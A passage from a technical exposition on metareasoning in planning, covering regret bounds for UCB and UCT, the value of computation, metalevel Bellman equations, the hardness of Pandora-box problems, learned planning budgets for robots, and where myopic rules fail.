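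where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best two actions and $D$ is a constant that depends on the rates. The clause about assignment is there because a strategy that always picks the first action would have no regret when that action happened to be the best. For UCB, $\varepsilon(n)$ is $\ln n$, and the right-hand side becomes a power of $n$. Its simple regret can therefore fall only polynomially, whatever rule the planner uses to make the final choice. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) compresses the theorem to one line: simple regret is at least $\exp(-C R_n)$ for some constant $C$.

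The proof rests on bad luck. Suppose that the best action has failed in every simulation so far. After $m$ simulations this has probability $(1-\theta)^m$, and while it lasts the planner cannot tell the action from a worthless one. Under uniform sampling, $m$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the probability shrinks exponentially. A strategy with low cumulative regret must give up on the action much sooner, because in another problem the action really would be worthless and continuing would be expensive. If it gives up after about $c \ln n$ simulations, the probability of the unlucky run is

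$$(1-\theta)^{c\ln n} = n^{-c\ln\frac{1}{1-\theta}}$$

which shrinks only as a power of $n$.

Even within the UCB family, Bubeck and colleagues found that a larger exploration constant improves the guarantee on simple regret but worsens the one on cumulative regret. Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, later proved that no algorithm can be optimal both at minimising cumulative regret and at identifying the best option within a fixed budget. Their algorithm has a parameter that makes it near-optimal for one goal or the other. Domshlak and Feldman (2013), in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, point out that the polynomial limit on UCB1 also applies to UCT, and argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for a planner picking its next action.

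### Why UCB often wins anyway

In practice, UCB often has lower simple regret than uniform sampling. Bubeck and colleagues tested both on problems with twenty actions, averaging over 10,000 runs. In one test, uniform sampling was competitive for roughly the first 80 simulations, after which the UCB-based strategies were ahead. Uniform sampling never caught up within the budgets they plotted. They explain that by the time it would have, the simple regret is usually too small for the computer to represent, and they advise applying their lower bound only to very large $n$. Tolpin and Shimony also note that UCB appears to have lower simple regret in experiments, although its proven bound is worse.

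Uniform sampling wastes most of a limited budget on clearly poor actions. Suppose there are twenty actions and 400 simulations, and the best two actions have success rates near 0.5 that differ by 0.1. Uniform sampling gives each action 20 simulations, and the better of the two then has the lower average about 26% of the time. Giving 100 simulations to each of these two and dividing the other 200 among the remaining eighteen reduces this to about 8%. UCB behaves similarly because it soon concentrates on the actions with the best averages. It then gives too many simulations to the single leading action, but this matters only with a very large budget.

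A planner choosing among dozens of moves with a few hundred or a few thousand simulations is usually in the range where UCB does better than uniform sampling, so the theorem by itself is weak evidence against UCT at practical budgets. Beating uniform sampling is not strong evidence for UCT either, because uniform sampling is a weak baseline. A rule can also concentrate simulations on the leading actions without favouring one of them as heavily as UCB does.

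The success of UCT-based programs does not settle the matter either. Domshlak and Feldman found that the strongest ones all combined UCT with other ways of estimating move values, and they judged UCT's own contribution to be marginal. The Go program MoGo, for example, also estimated a move's value quickly by pooling results from related positions. With this addition, the best setting for UCB1's exploration constant was zero, which removes the exploration bonus.

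### One fixed problem or an average over many

The exponential rate describes a single problem with fixed gaps between the actions. Bayesian simple regret averages over every problem the planner considers possible, including near ties, and falls much more slowly. The table below shows both for the A and B example, where the planner runs a set number of simulations of B and then acts. The middle column is the planner's expected regret averaged over its initial beliefs, and the last column is its expected regret when B's true success rate is 0.5.

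| Simulations of B | Average over the uniform prior | If B's success rate is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.0012 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 0.00012 | about 0.00000000001 |

From ten simulations onwards, each tenfold increase in the budget cuts the average regret roughly tenfold. With B fixed at 0.5, the last tenfold increase cuts the regret by a factor of more than a hundred million.

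After $n$ simulations, the planner can still confuse A and B when the gap between them is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ or less. Under a smooth prior, such near ties have a probability of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a mistake in one of them loses about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in value, so their contribution to expected simple regret is of order $1/n$. Komiyama, Ariu and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this in *Rate-optimal Bayesian Simple Regret in Best Arm Identification*, for priors that meet certain continuity conditions. With a budget of $T$ samples, the leading part of the Bayesian simple regret comes from problems with a gap smaller than $\sqrt{\log T / T}$.

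The two standards can recommend different strategies. *Suboptimal Performance of the Bayes Optimal Algorithm in Frequentist Best Arm Identification* (2022) proves that the strategy with the lowest possible Bayesian simple regret does not achieve an exponential rate on fixed problems. A planner guided by the value of computation therefore aims for the best average over its prior, but gives up the exponential guarantee that uniform sampling has on every fixed problem. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how reliable the prior is.

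### Information gain is a different quantity

A computation can be valued by how much uncertainty it removes, without referring to action values. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits for a question whose possible answers have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The information gain of a computation is the expected reduction in the entropy of whatever question the planner cares about, such as which action is best.

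Tuisov identifies a task for which information gain equals decision value. The planner must announce a probability for each possible answer, and it loses $-\log q$ if it gave probability $q$ to the correct answer (logarithmic loss). It minimizes its expected loss by announcing its current beliefs, and that expected loss is the entropy of those beliefs. The value of a computation is the expected reduction in this loss, so it equals the information gain.

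A planner that has to act faces a different loss, so the same computation has a different value. The next table shows the value of one simulation of B under three tasks.

| Task after the simulation | Loss | Value if A is worth 0.6 | Value if A is worth 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A or B | Simple regret | 0.033 | 0 |
| Say which is better | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Give the probability that B is better | Logarithmic | 0.18 bits | 0.16 bits |

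For the middle task, the value is the expected rise in the planner's confidence in its most likely answer. When A is worth 0.6, the planner is initially 60% sure that A is better. After a success it is 64% sure that B is better, and after a failure it is 84% sure that A is better, so its average confidence rises to 74%. Changing A's value from 0.6 to 0.7 hardly affects the information gain but reduces the decision value to zero.

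Information gain can also rank computations in the wrong order, and Tuisov proves that there is no limit to how badly. The proof uses two independent unknown bits. One, $X$, is a fair coin. The other, $W$, equals 1 with probability $q$, which is below one half. The planner must guess both, and its loss is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,[X \text{ wrong}] + [W \text{ wrong}]}{1+\varepsilon}$$

where each bracket is 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 otherwise. In the driver's terms, $X$ could be which of two lanes at the ferry terminal moves slightly faster, and $W$ whether the bridge on the way there is closed. One computation reveals $X$ and another reveals $W$.

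If $q = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a planner that runs no computations guesses $X$ wrongly half the time and loses 0.01/1.01 for each mistake. It guesses that $W$ is 0, which is wrong a tenth of the time, and loses 1/1.01 for each mistake.

| Computation | Information gain | Decision value |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal $X$ | 1 bit | 0.005 |
| Reveal $W$ | 0.47 bits | 0.099 |

A planner that maximises information gain reveals $X$ and gets one twentieth of the value it could have had. In general the fraction is $\varepsilon/(2q)$, which can be arbitrarily small. Ignoring irrelevant facts would not fix this, because both bits are part of the correct decision. Entropy measures how unsure the planner is about each bit but not how much value it would lose by getting that bit wrong.

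Low information does cap the value. If the loss lies between 0 and $L_{\max}$ and depends on the world only through the question being asked, Tuisov shows that

$$\mathrm{VOC} \le L_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{I}{2}}$$

where $I$ is the information gain in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). If the largest loss is 1 and a simulation costs 0.01, the planner can skip any computation that yields less than 0.0002 nats, provided that it would act straight afterwards. The cap is much too loose to rank computations. It is 0.59 for revealing $X$ and 0.40 for revealing $W$, so it puts them in the wrong order too.

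The condition on the loss also matters because simple regret depends on how much better the best action is, as well as on which action it is. The planner therefore has to measure information about the action values. For one simulation of B with A at 0.6, the information about B's success rate is 0.19 nats and the largest possible loss is 0.6. The cap on the simulation's value is then 0.19, nearly six times the true value of 0.033.

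Information gain has one advantage over the myopic value in that it can be positive for a simulation that is useful only when followed by others. With A at 0.7, one simulation of B has a myopic value of zero but an information gain of 0.16 bits. Two simulations together have a decision value of about 0.017, because two successes, which occur with probability 1/3, would raise B's mean to 0.75 and change the choice. A planner that looks only one simulation ahead would stop before simulating B.

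## The best sequence of computations and when to stop

The value of a simulation depends on what the planner does next. Suppose A is worth 0.7, B has a uniform prior, and each simulation costs 0.01. One simulation of B is worthless by itself but can be worth running as the first of several.

| Plan | Expected gain in the chosen action | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
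| Simulate B once | 0 | 0.010 | −0.010 |
| Simulate B three times | 0.025 | 0.030 | −0.005 |
| Simulate B up to three times, but stop after a failure | 0.025 | 0.018 | +0.007 |

Three successes have a probability of 1/4 and raise B's mean to 0.8, which is 0.1 better than A. A single failure leaves B's mean at 0.6 or below, so the planner can stop simulating B after the first failure. This reduces the average number of simulations from three to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83. The first simulation is worth running, but only if the planner will continue after a success and stop after a failure.

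### The metalevel decision problem

Hay and colleagues treat the choice of computations as a Markov decision process, like the driver's journey but with beliefs in place of places.

- A state is the list of results so far, which determines the planner's belief state $\beta$.
- The moves are the available computations plus one move that stops and acts.
- A computation leads to a new belief state, with probabilities that the planner calculates from its current beliefs.
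- Each computation has a reward of $-c$, where $c$ is its price. Stopping has a reward equal to the highest posterior mean.

The total reward is therefore the expected value of the action finally chosen minus the price of all the computations. If $V(\beta)$ is the most that a planner can expect from belief state $\beta$ onwards, then

$$V(\beta) = \max\left\{\max_a \mu_a(\beta),\; \max_e\left(-c + \mathbb{E}[V(\beta')]\right)\right\}$$

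where $e$ ranges over the computations and $\beta'$ is the belief state after the result. The first option is to stop, and the second is to run the best computation and then continue optimally. The net value of a computation, if the planner will choose all later ones optimally, is

$$-c + \mathbb{E}[V(\beta')] - \max_a \mu_a(\beta)$$

This replaces the highest posterior mean after the computation with $V(\beta')$, which also includes what the planner could gain from further computation. The optimal planner stops when the resulting value of computation is zero or negative for every computation.

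Some planners have a fixed budget instead of a price. If $n$ computations remain, the equation becomes

$$V_n(\beta) = \max\left\{\max_a \mu_a(\beta),\; \max_e \mathbb{E}[V_{n-1}(\beta')]\right\}$$

with $V_0(\beta) = \max_a \mu_a(\beta)$. The remaining budget is now part of the state, so the best next computation can change as the budget runs down. Tuisov gives both equations in terms of loss, and allows computations that differ in cost, affect several beliefs at once or make new computations available, as expanding a node does. When costs differ, a common shortcut is to pick the computation with the highest ratio of value to cost. Tuisov points out that this is not optimal in general, because the priced problem subtracts the cost and the budgeted problem compares what the planner could do with the remainder.

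### How long an optimal planner computes

The optimal planner's expected number of computations, $\mathbb{E}[N]$, has a simple limit. No amount of simulation can make the final choice better on average than a choice made with perfect information, so the planner's expected net result is at most $\mathbb{E}[\max_a \theta_a] - c\,\mathbb{E}[N]$. It must also be at least $\max_a \mu_a$, which the planner could have by stopping at once. Therefore

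$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max_a \theta_a] - \max_a \mu_a}{c}$$

An optimal planner's average number of simulations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the amount each simulation subtracts from the reward. In the example with A at 0.7, the value of perfect information is 0.045, so if each simulation subtracts 0.01, the planner runs at most 4.5 simulations on average. Hay and colleagues proved this bound and also conclude that an optimal planner stops with probability one.

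The bound limits the average but not any single run. Suppose that A is worth exactly 1/2 and B's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so after $s$ successes and $f$ failures the odds are

$$\frac{P(\theta = 2/3)}{P(\theta = 1/3)} = 2^{s-f}$$

The planner's beliefs depend only on the difference $s - f$, so a planner with ten successes and ten failures has the same beliefs as one that has not started.

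If each simulation subtracts 0.005 from the payoff, the optimal planner simulates B while $s - f$ is −1, 0 or 1, and stops when it reaches 2 or −2. Starting from zero, $s - f$ returns to zero after two simulations if one succeeds and the other fails, which has probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, whichever success rate is the true one. (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, but the argument is the same.) The planner runs 3.6 simulations on average, but there is no upper limit on how many it may run. For example, with probability 0.0015, $s - f$ is back at zero after sixteen simulations and the planner will run at least two more.

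By then it will have spent at least 0.09, more than the 0.083 that perfect information was worth at the start. A planner can be right to spend more on a decision than the decision is worth, because the cost of past simulations can't be recovered. After the first sixteen simulations, its beliefs are the same as at the beginning, so if it was right to simulate then, it is right to simulate now.

The uniform prior behaves differently. Each result moves the mean less as the counts grow, and eventually no further simulation can pay for itself. If A has a known value $\lambda$ and B has a uniform prior, Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal planner runs at most about

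$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{c} - 3$$

simulations. With $\lambda = 0.7$ and $c = 0.01$ this is 18. The planner can therefore solve the Bellman equation exactly by working backwards from the longest possible run. The work grows with $1/c^2$, so a price ten times lower takes about a hundred times as much work.

### Why no fixed score per action is optimal

Solving the equation becomes much harder with several uncertain actions, since the number of belief states multiplies with each one. It would help if the planner could score each action using only its beliefs about that action, then always simulate the one with the highest score. The statistician John Gittins proved that such a rule is optimal for slot machines with independent payouts, when winnings are discounted by a constant factor per play.

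Hay and colleagues show that it fails for computations. Their example has three actions. Action 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, action 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and action 3 has a known value $\lambda$. The planner can observe the exact value of action 1 or of action 2, and each observation subtracts 0.2 from its total reward.

Before any observation, action 1 has a mean of 0 and action 2 a mean of 1. If $\lambda = 0$, the planner would take action 2. Observing action 1 reveals a value of 1.5 half the time, which is 0.5 more than the mean of action 2, so the observation raises the expected value by 0.25. Observing action 2 by itself adds nothing, because even its lower value of 0.25 is better than the alternatives.

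If $\lambda = 1$, observing action 1 still gains 0.25. But if action 2 turns out to be worth 0.25, the planner can now take action 3 instead and gain 0.75. This happens half the time, so observing action 2 gains 0.375.

| Value of action 3 | Observe first | Gain from this observation alone | Net value if later choices are optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 1 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 0 | Action 2 | 0 | 0.0125 |
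| 1 | Action 1 | 0.25 | 0.1375 |
| 1 | Action 2 | 0.375 | 0.200 |

The last column includes the price and the option of a second observation. It is best to observe action 1 first when $\lambda = 0$ and action 2 first when $\lambda = 1$, although the planner's beliefs about each action do not change with $\lambda$. A score that depended only on those beliefs would rank the actions the same way in both cases.

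A small change to the rules brings the fixed score back. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman described a searcher facing closed boxes, each with a prize of unknown value and a price for opening it, who may take a prize only after opening its box. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, state Weitzman's solution. Each box gets an index $\tau$ that satisfies

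$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v-\tau, 0)] = c$$

where $v$ is the prize and $c$ the price of opening. The searcher opens boxes in order of their indices and stops when the best prize found exceeds every remaining index. For the example above, the indices are 1.1 for action 1 and 1.35 for action 2, so a searcher who had to look before taking would examine action 2 first whether $\lambda$ was 0 or 1.

A planner can take action 2 without examining it, based on its mean, and if $\lambda = 0$ it does better to keep action 2 as a fallback and examine action 1. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial on these rules, explains that when inspection is compulsory, the searcher can only open a closed box, but when it is optional, the searcher can also take the box unopened.

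### How hard the problem is

Optional inspection also makes the best plan hard to compute. Fu and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, so a fast method would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which none is known. The problem is NP-hard even if every prize is worth 0, 1/2 or 1, though a fast method exists if every prize is worth 0 or 1. The hard part is choosing the order of inspection. Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, show that an optimal searcher can follow one preset order until it finds a sufficiently large prize, and then switch once to Weitzman's rule. There is at most one box that this searcher would ever take unopened. Fu and colleagues show that choosing the preset order can require deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums.

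These results apply to exact observations, but a simulation usually gives only partial information. *Combinatorial Selection with Costly Information* (2024) reports that versions of the box problem with several stages or kinds of inspection are also typically NP-hard.

A limited budget causes similar problems. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a robot that can dig at one of three sites or walk away, but has time for only some of its tests.

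| Option | Chance of metal | Value if found | Time for test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Site B, silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Site C, copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not dig | | 1 (certain) | |

The tests for silver and copper are exact, and the test for gold is wrong one time in fifteen. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, only gold could be better, so it should test for gold next. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing the best first test in problems of this kind is NP-hard, even if one test settles each option's value and every value is −1, 0 or 1. A related problem, in which a robot chooses questions to work out what situation it is in, is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe is harder.

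Hardness results describe the worst case, and some of these problems have good approximations. Beyhaghi and Cai consider a small set of simple plans, one for each box that the searcher might take unopened and one that always opens a box before taking it. The best of these plans always achieves at least 80% of the optimal expected payoff. Both 2022 papers also give methods that come as close to the optimum as desired in polynomial time, although the work grows quickly as the permitted error shrinks. So a good solution may take little computation even in problems too large to solve exactly, at least when one observation settles an action's value and the actions are independent. A search tree generally meets neither condition. Tuisov concludes that solving the Bellman equations for computation is generally as difficult as the original search.

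### The regress objection

Choosing a computation also takes computation. If a planner should think about an action only when that is worthwhile, it seems that it should also choose what to think about only when that is worthwhile, and so on without end. The economist Reinhard Selten used this regress to argue against the whole idea of optimising under cognitive limits. As *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes it, an agent with an unfamiliar problem must choose an alternative, decide how to spend its time on that choice, decide how to spend its time on that decision, and so on. If every level takes some minimum amount of time, the total is infinite. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) rejects metareasoning as a model of limited agents partly for this reason.

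The objection holds for an agent that must optimise at every level while it is deciding. The replies all drop that requirement in different ways.

One way to avoid the regress is for the designer to optimise the whole program instead of each choice of computation. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines an agent as bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. The designer compares programs by their results, counting the time they spend computing. The best program might use a crude rule to choose its computations, or none at all, and it doesn't need to check while running that the rule is a good one. The designer still has to find the best program, and Russell and Subramanian do this only for simple classes of machine.

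Another is to make the top level so cheap that its cost hardly matters. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, suppose that the quality of an answer rises with thinking time $t$ as $1 - e^{-kt}$ and that each second of delay costs $c$. The best time to stop is when the two rates are equal, which gives a formula that a program can evaluate in a fixed time:

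$$t^* = -\frac{\ln(c/k)}{k}$$

With $k = 0.1$ and $c = 0.04$, the program should think for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. Doubling the delay penalty $c$ to 0.08 cuts this to 2.23 seconds and a net value of 0.02. If calculating the stopping time takes a hundredth of a second, it reduces the net value by only 0.0004 when $c = 0.04$, so the program would gain little by first considering whether to do the calculation. However, the program must know the shape of its own progress curve. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) accepts more bluntly that the highest level of reasoning will not be optimal.

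The third reply is that the optimising can be done before the agent faces its decision. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that evolution or development could have done it. A programmer can also do it through training. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets up the metalevel decision problem with a fixed penalty per computation and has a program learn a rule for choosing among computations. The training may take a lot of computation, but the same rule can then be used for many decisions, provided they resemble those in training.

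### Where the price comes from

Every result for computations with a cost depends on $c$, the cost of one computation, which must be in the same units as the value of an action. The conversion is easy if computing time is for sale and the actions earn money. In a game, thinking longer now leaves less time for later moves, so $c$ is the value of giving one more simulation to a future decision. Hay and colleagues doubted that a program could estimate this value accurately, and in Go they set $c$ by experiment.

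A fixed budget avoids the conversion, but someone has to set the budget. The program also spends as much time on an easy decision as on a hard one, unless it can save unused time for later decisions.

In many physical tasks, taking time to think can lead to a worse outcome. A driver who thinks too long at a junction, for example, may miss the ferry. This loss is already part of the original problem, so the planner needs no separate penalty for thinking, provided that its model includes what happens while it thinks.

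### Thinking and acting in one currency

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) applies this idea to a Markov decision process in which an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. One of the agent's actions is to only think. Like any other action, thinking has a cost and may change the state of the world. For example, wind may move a drone while it plans. A state of the combined problem consists of the state of the world and the exact state of the agent's planning program. At every step, the agent either thinks or takes the action that the program currently recommends. The value of computation is the expected cost of taking the recommended action minus the expected cost of thinking.

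Lin and colleagues proved that solving this combined problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planning program to completion. This does not contradict the hardness results above, because the agent here has a single planning program and chooses only when to run it, not which of many uncertain computations to run. The proof works by running the planning program to the end and recording every state it passes through, so the agent may solve the original problem completely before deciding whether to plan. Lin and colleagues call optimal metareasoning impractical, and note that accounting for the computation it uses leads back to the regress.

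Their practical method assumes that the agent will think for at most one more cycle. Its planner keeps an upper bound on the cost of each action and lowers that bound as it runs. The method predicts that the next drop in each bound will be some fraction of the last drop, with every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. In the better of two versions, the fraction is the same for all actions.

Suppose that the bounds for two actions are 10 and 11, and that the last cycle of thinking lowered them by 1 and 4. If the next drop is a fraction $\rho$ of the last, the new bounds will be $10 - \rho$ and $11 - 4\rho$. The second action becomes the better choice when $\rho$ exceeds 1/3, and the average saving over all values of $\rho$ from 0 to 1 is 2/3. If the agent stays in place while it thinks, it should run another cycle if the cycle costs less than 2/3.

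Lin and colleagues tested the method in simulated worlds on a 100 × 100 grid with winds, averaging over 1,000 runs per condition. They compared it with simpler rules, such as planning for a fixed number of cycles at the start or thinking at random with a fixed probability. The table compares the cost of reaching the goal using the agent's initial rule of thumb with the cost under a perfect plan that took no time to compute. Their ratio is the most that planning could reduce the cost.

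| World | Initial cost | Perfect-plan cost | Ratio | Result of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winds, price of thinking varied | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 | Beat every simpler rule |
| Winds, price of acting varied | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 | Beat every simpler rule |
| Very expensive to think or act at the start | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 | Did well; planning only at the start did very badly |
| Agent drifts while thinking, mostly away from the goal | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 | Small gains |
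| Agent drifts while thinking, with helpful winds near the top edge | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 | Much better than without the helpful winds |

In the fourth world, one to three cycles of thinking at the start were close to optimal. The method sometimes did much worse because the wind could carry the agent to a place where it had no record of earlier drops. The agent then had to think again, and the wind carried it somewhere else it had never been. The method also ignores the value of later thinking. Lin and colleagues tried looking several cycles ahead, but prediction errors accumulated and performance was poor.

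### Learned computation budgets for robots

Recent work trains programs to decide how long to think. In *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), a learned rule chooses between reacting at once and planning for a number of time steps. *When to Plan* (2026) also treats planning as an option that takes time, and criticises earlier methods for assuming that planning and reacting are equally fast.

*Learning Robot Metareasoning* (Magnino, Marino and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to robots. A moving robot has to keep acting while it plans, so it follows its current plan without correction for $h$ control steps as it computes the next one. A larger $h$ allows a better plan but lengthens the time during which the robot can't react. A small neural network chooses $h$ each time, which also sets the amount of computation. Its inputs are the robot's situation, the previous $h$, the current plan and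 some statistics from the planner, such as how soon the plan might break a safety limit and how far the last predictions were from what happened.

The network learns by trial and error to maximise the task's ordinary reward, with no penalty for computing, but computing for too long makes a collision more likely. Magnino and colleagues define the value of a budget $h$ as the expected total reward from choosing it now and following the learned rule afterwards. Subtracting the value of $h = 1$ gives the value of computing for longer than the minimum. The value therefore includes the effects of later choices, as in the Bellman equation, although the network's estimates are approximate.

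In the main test, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles. Each control step lasted a tenth of a second. The table shows the share of 100 simulated runs that succeeded in each layout.

| Layout | Learned budget | Always $h=1$ | Always $h=5$ | Always $h=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall and three moving obstacles | 97% | 12% | 73% | 63% |
| Merging past a crossing robot | 100% | 100% | 63% | 61% |
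| Five obstacles moving sideways | 99% | 78% | 92% | 8% |

No fixed budget did well in all three layouts. At the merge, constant reaction succeeded every time, but the learned rule had a better total reward (−385 against −460) and a smoother path. It planned for longer at the start to find a safe route, and cut $h$ to 1 while passing the other robot. The same network also controlled a real robot, which behaved similarly. Without the planner's statistics, the overall success rate fell from 98% to 86%.

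In a harder test, a simulated drone carrying a load on a cable had to stop steadily at two targets in turn. It succeeded in 80% of trials with the learned budget and in none with any fixed budget. In a third task, a simulated arm pushed a T-shaped block into place. The network chose $h = 8$ every time and exactly matched the best fixed budget, with an average position error of 0.65 cm. The planner's model of that task was perfect and nothing disturbed the block, so there was little reason to vary the budget.

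Training took 2,500 updates of 2,048 decisions each, or about five million decisions per network. This puts the third reply to the regress into practice, since almost all the work of learning when to think came before the robot had to act. Magnino and colleagues compared their rule only with fixed budgets, so it is unclear how it would compare with a method like Lin and colleagues', which needs no training and estimates the value of computation as it runs.

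## Valuing one computation at a time, and what goes wrong

Few planners solve the metalevel decision problem. Most follow the myopic rule, which values each computation as if the planner would act straight after it, runs the one with the highest net value, and stops when no net value is positive. Russell and Wefald derived this rule from their single-step assumption. With a fixed budget of computations instead of a penalty for each one, it becomes the knowledge-gradient procedure. People also use the rule outside tree search. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton explain in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that choosing the best next test exactly means considering every possible sequence of tests. Decision analysts and designers of expert systems avoided that work by assuming that only one more test would follow.

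### Stopping too soon

The rule fails when a single result is too weak to change the planner's choice. If A is worth 0.7 and B has a uniform prior, one simulation of B has zero value, so the myopic planner takes A immediately. It would do so even if a simulation reduced its payoff by only a millionth, although perfect information about B is worth 0.045.

Two simulations together are worth 0.0167, since two successes would raise B's mean to 0.75. A planner that stops after a first failure runs 1.5 simulations on average, so this plan is worthwhile if the penalty per simulation is below about 0.011. Allowing a third simulation after two successes raises that limit to about 0.0136, the highest limit of any plan.

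After one success, the next simulation has a myopic value of 0.033, so the myopic planner would run it even if 0.03 were deducted for doing so. But the planner would not accept any deduction for the first simulation, which it has to run before it can reach the second.

Tolpin and Shimony point out that this happens often in Monte Carlo tree search, because returns usually have an upper limit and one more result barely moves an average. After 100 simulations of an action that started with a uniform prior, another result moves its mean by less than 0.01. If every action has had 100 simulations and the current best leads by 0.02, no single simulation can change the choice. A planner that is penalised for each simulation then stops, however small the penalty. A planner with a fixed number of simulations continues, but it has no basis for choosing between them because their values are all zero.

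### Returns that rise before they fall

The value of repeated measurements can rise slowly at first, then steeply, and then level off. Powell and Ryzhov's textbook *Optimal Learning* calls this the S-curve effect and shows it with normal beliefs. Measuring an option $n$ times is equivalent to measuring it once with $n$ times the precision, so the closed form for one simulation still applies if the typical shift $t$ becomes

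$$t(n) = \sqrt{\sigma^2 - \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \frac{n}{s^2}\right)^{-1}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the belief and $s$ that of the noise. In the textbook's example, an option trails the best one by 5 and the belief has a standard deviation of 1.5. The table gives the value of $n$ measurements of that option in millionths.

| Measurements | Total value, noise 1 | Total value, noise 2.5 | Average per measurement, noise 2.5 |
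|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| 5 | 92 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 124 | 26 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 144 | 65 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 158 | 115 | 2.3 |

With the higher noise, one measurement is worth almost nothing, but fifty are worth nearly as much as fifty accurate ones. Even with low noise, the first measurement is worth less than the second. The formula gives 8.7 millionths for the first and a further 29 millionths for the second. Powell and Ryzhov present the low-noise case as one of steadily diminishing returns, which is true only from the second measurement on.

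They also state that the S-curve always appears when a result is simply success or failure, but that is too strong. If A is worth 0.6, the first simulation of B is worth 0.033, the second adds 0.017, the third adds nothing and the fourth adds 0.010. These gains shrink from the start and then rise again, so they don't follow an S.

Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, proved that returns diminish once every option has had enough measurements. Before that point, when there are many identical options, it is often better to ignore some completely than to spread the measurements evenly. Powell and Ryzhov give the example of a coach with fifty basketball players to try out and time for fifty shots, who learns almost nothing by giving each player one. In their illustration with fifty options and fifty measurements, it is best to measure every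 option once when measurements are accurate, but at the highest noise level they show, it is best to pick eight options arbitrarily and find the best of those.

One remedy is to value measurements in batches. For each option, the KG(\*) procedure finds the batch size with the highest average value per measurement and uses that average as the option's score. In the noisy example, the best batch is about 19 measurements, and its average value per measurement is about 600,000 times the value of taking just one. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, a guide to this research, reports good results for KG(\*) when the S-curve is pronounced. The procedure assumes that the budget is large enough to complete the batch. For smaller budgets, Powell and Ryzhov suggest tuning the batch size by trial.

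### What the myopic rule still guarantees

Hay and colleagues proved that the myopic rule never computes in a belief state where the optimal rule would stop. This is because the myopic rule runs a computation only if running it and then stopping is better than stopping at once, and the optimal rule could always do the same. The myopic rule may still stop too early, or run a different computation from the one the optimal rule would choose.

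Stopping now is optimal if the myopic rule would stop both now and in every belief state that more computation could lead to. To see why, suppose the planner kept computing. It would run its last computation in a belief state where the expected gain from one more computation is no greater than its cost, so it would do at least as well without that computation. The computation before it then becomes the last, and the same argument applies to it, and so on back to the first. The example with A at 0.7 fails the condition because a single success leads to a belief state in which the myopic rule would compute.

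This theorem leads to the limit on computation given in the previous section. Let A have a known value $\lambda$ and B a uniform prior. After $n$ simulations of B, one more has its highest value when B's mean is exactly $\lambda$. A success then has probability $\lambda$ and raises the mean by $(1-\lambda)/(n+3)$, so the value is

$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n+3}$$

Once $n$ is large enough that this is at most $c$, the myopic rule stops whatever the results so far, and it would also stop in every later belief state, since $n$ only grows. The optimal rule therefore runs at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$ simulations. With $\lambda = 0.7$ and $c = 0.001$, the limit is 207. Few runs come near it, because the value of perfect information limits the average to at most 45.

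With a fixed budget of any size, the myopic knowledge-gradient procedure is optimal for two options with normal beliefs. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* proves that with more options, the procedure's final choice has more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable expected value, provided that further measurements never become more valuable as results come in. The same paper proves that this condition fails for every independent normal prior when measurements are noisy. It also analyses a weaker condition, which averages the value of a set of measurements over all their possible results, but the S-curve in the table above is an average of that kind and violates it too.

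### Looking further along one action

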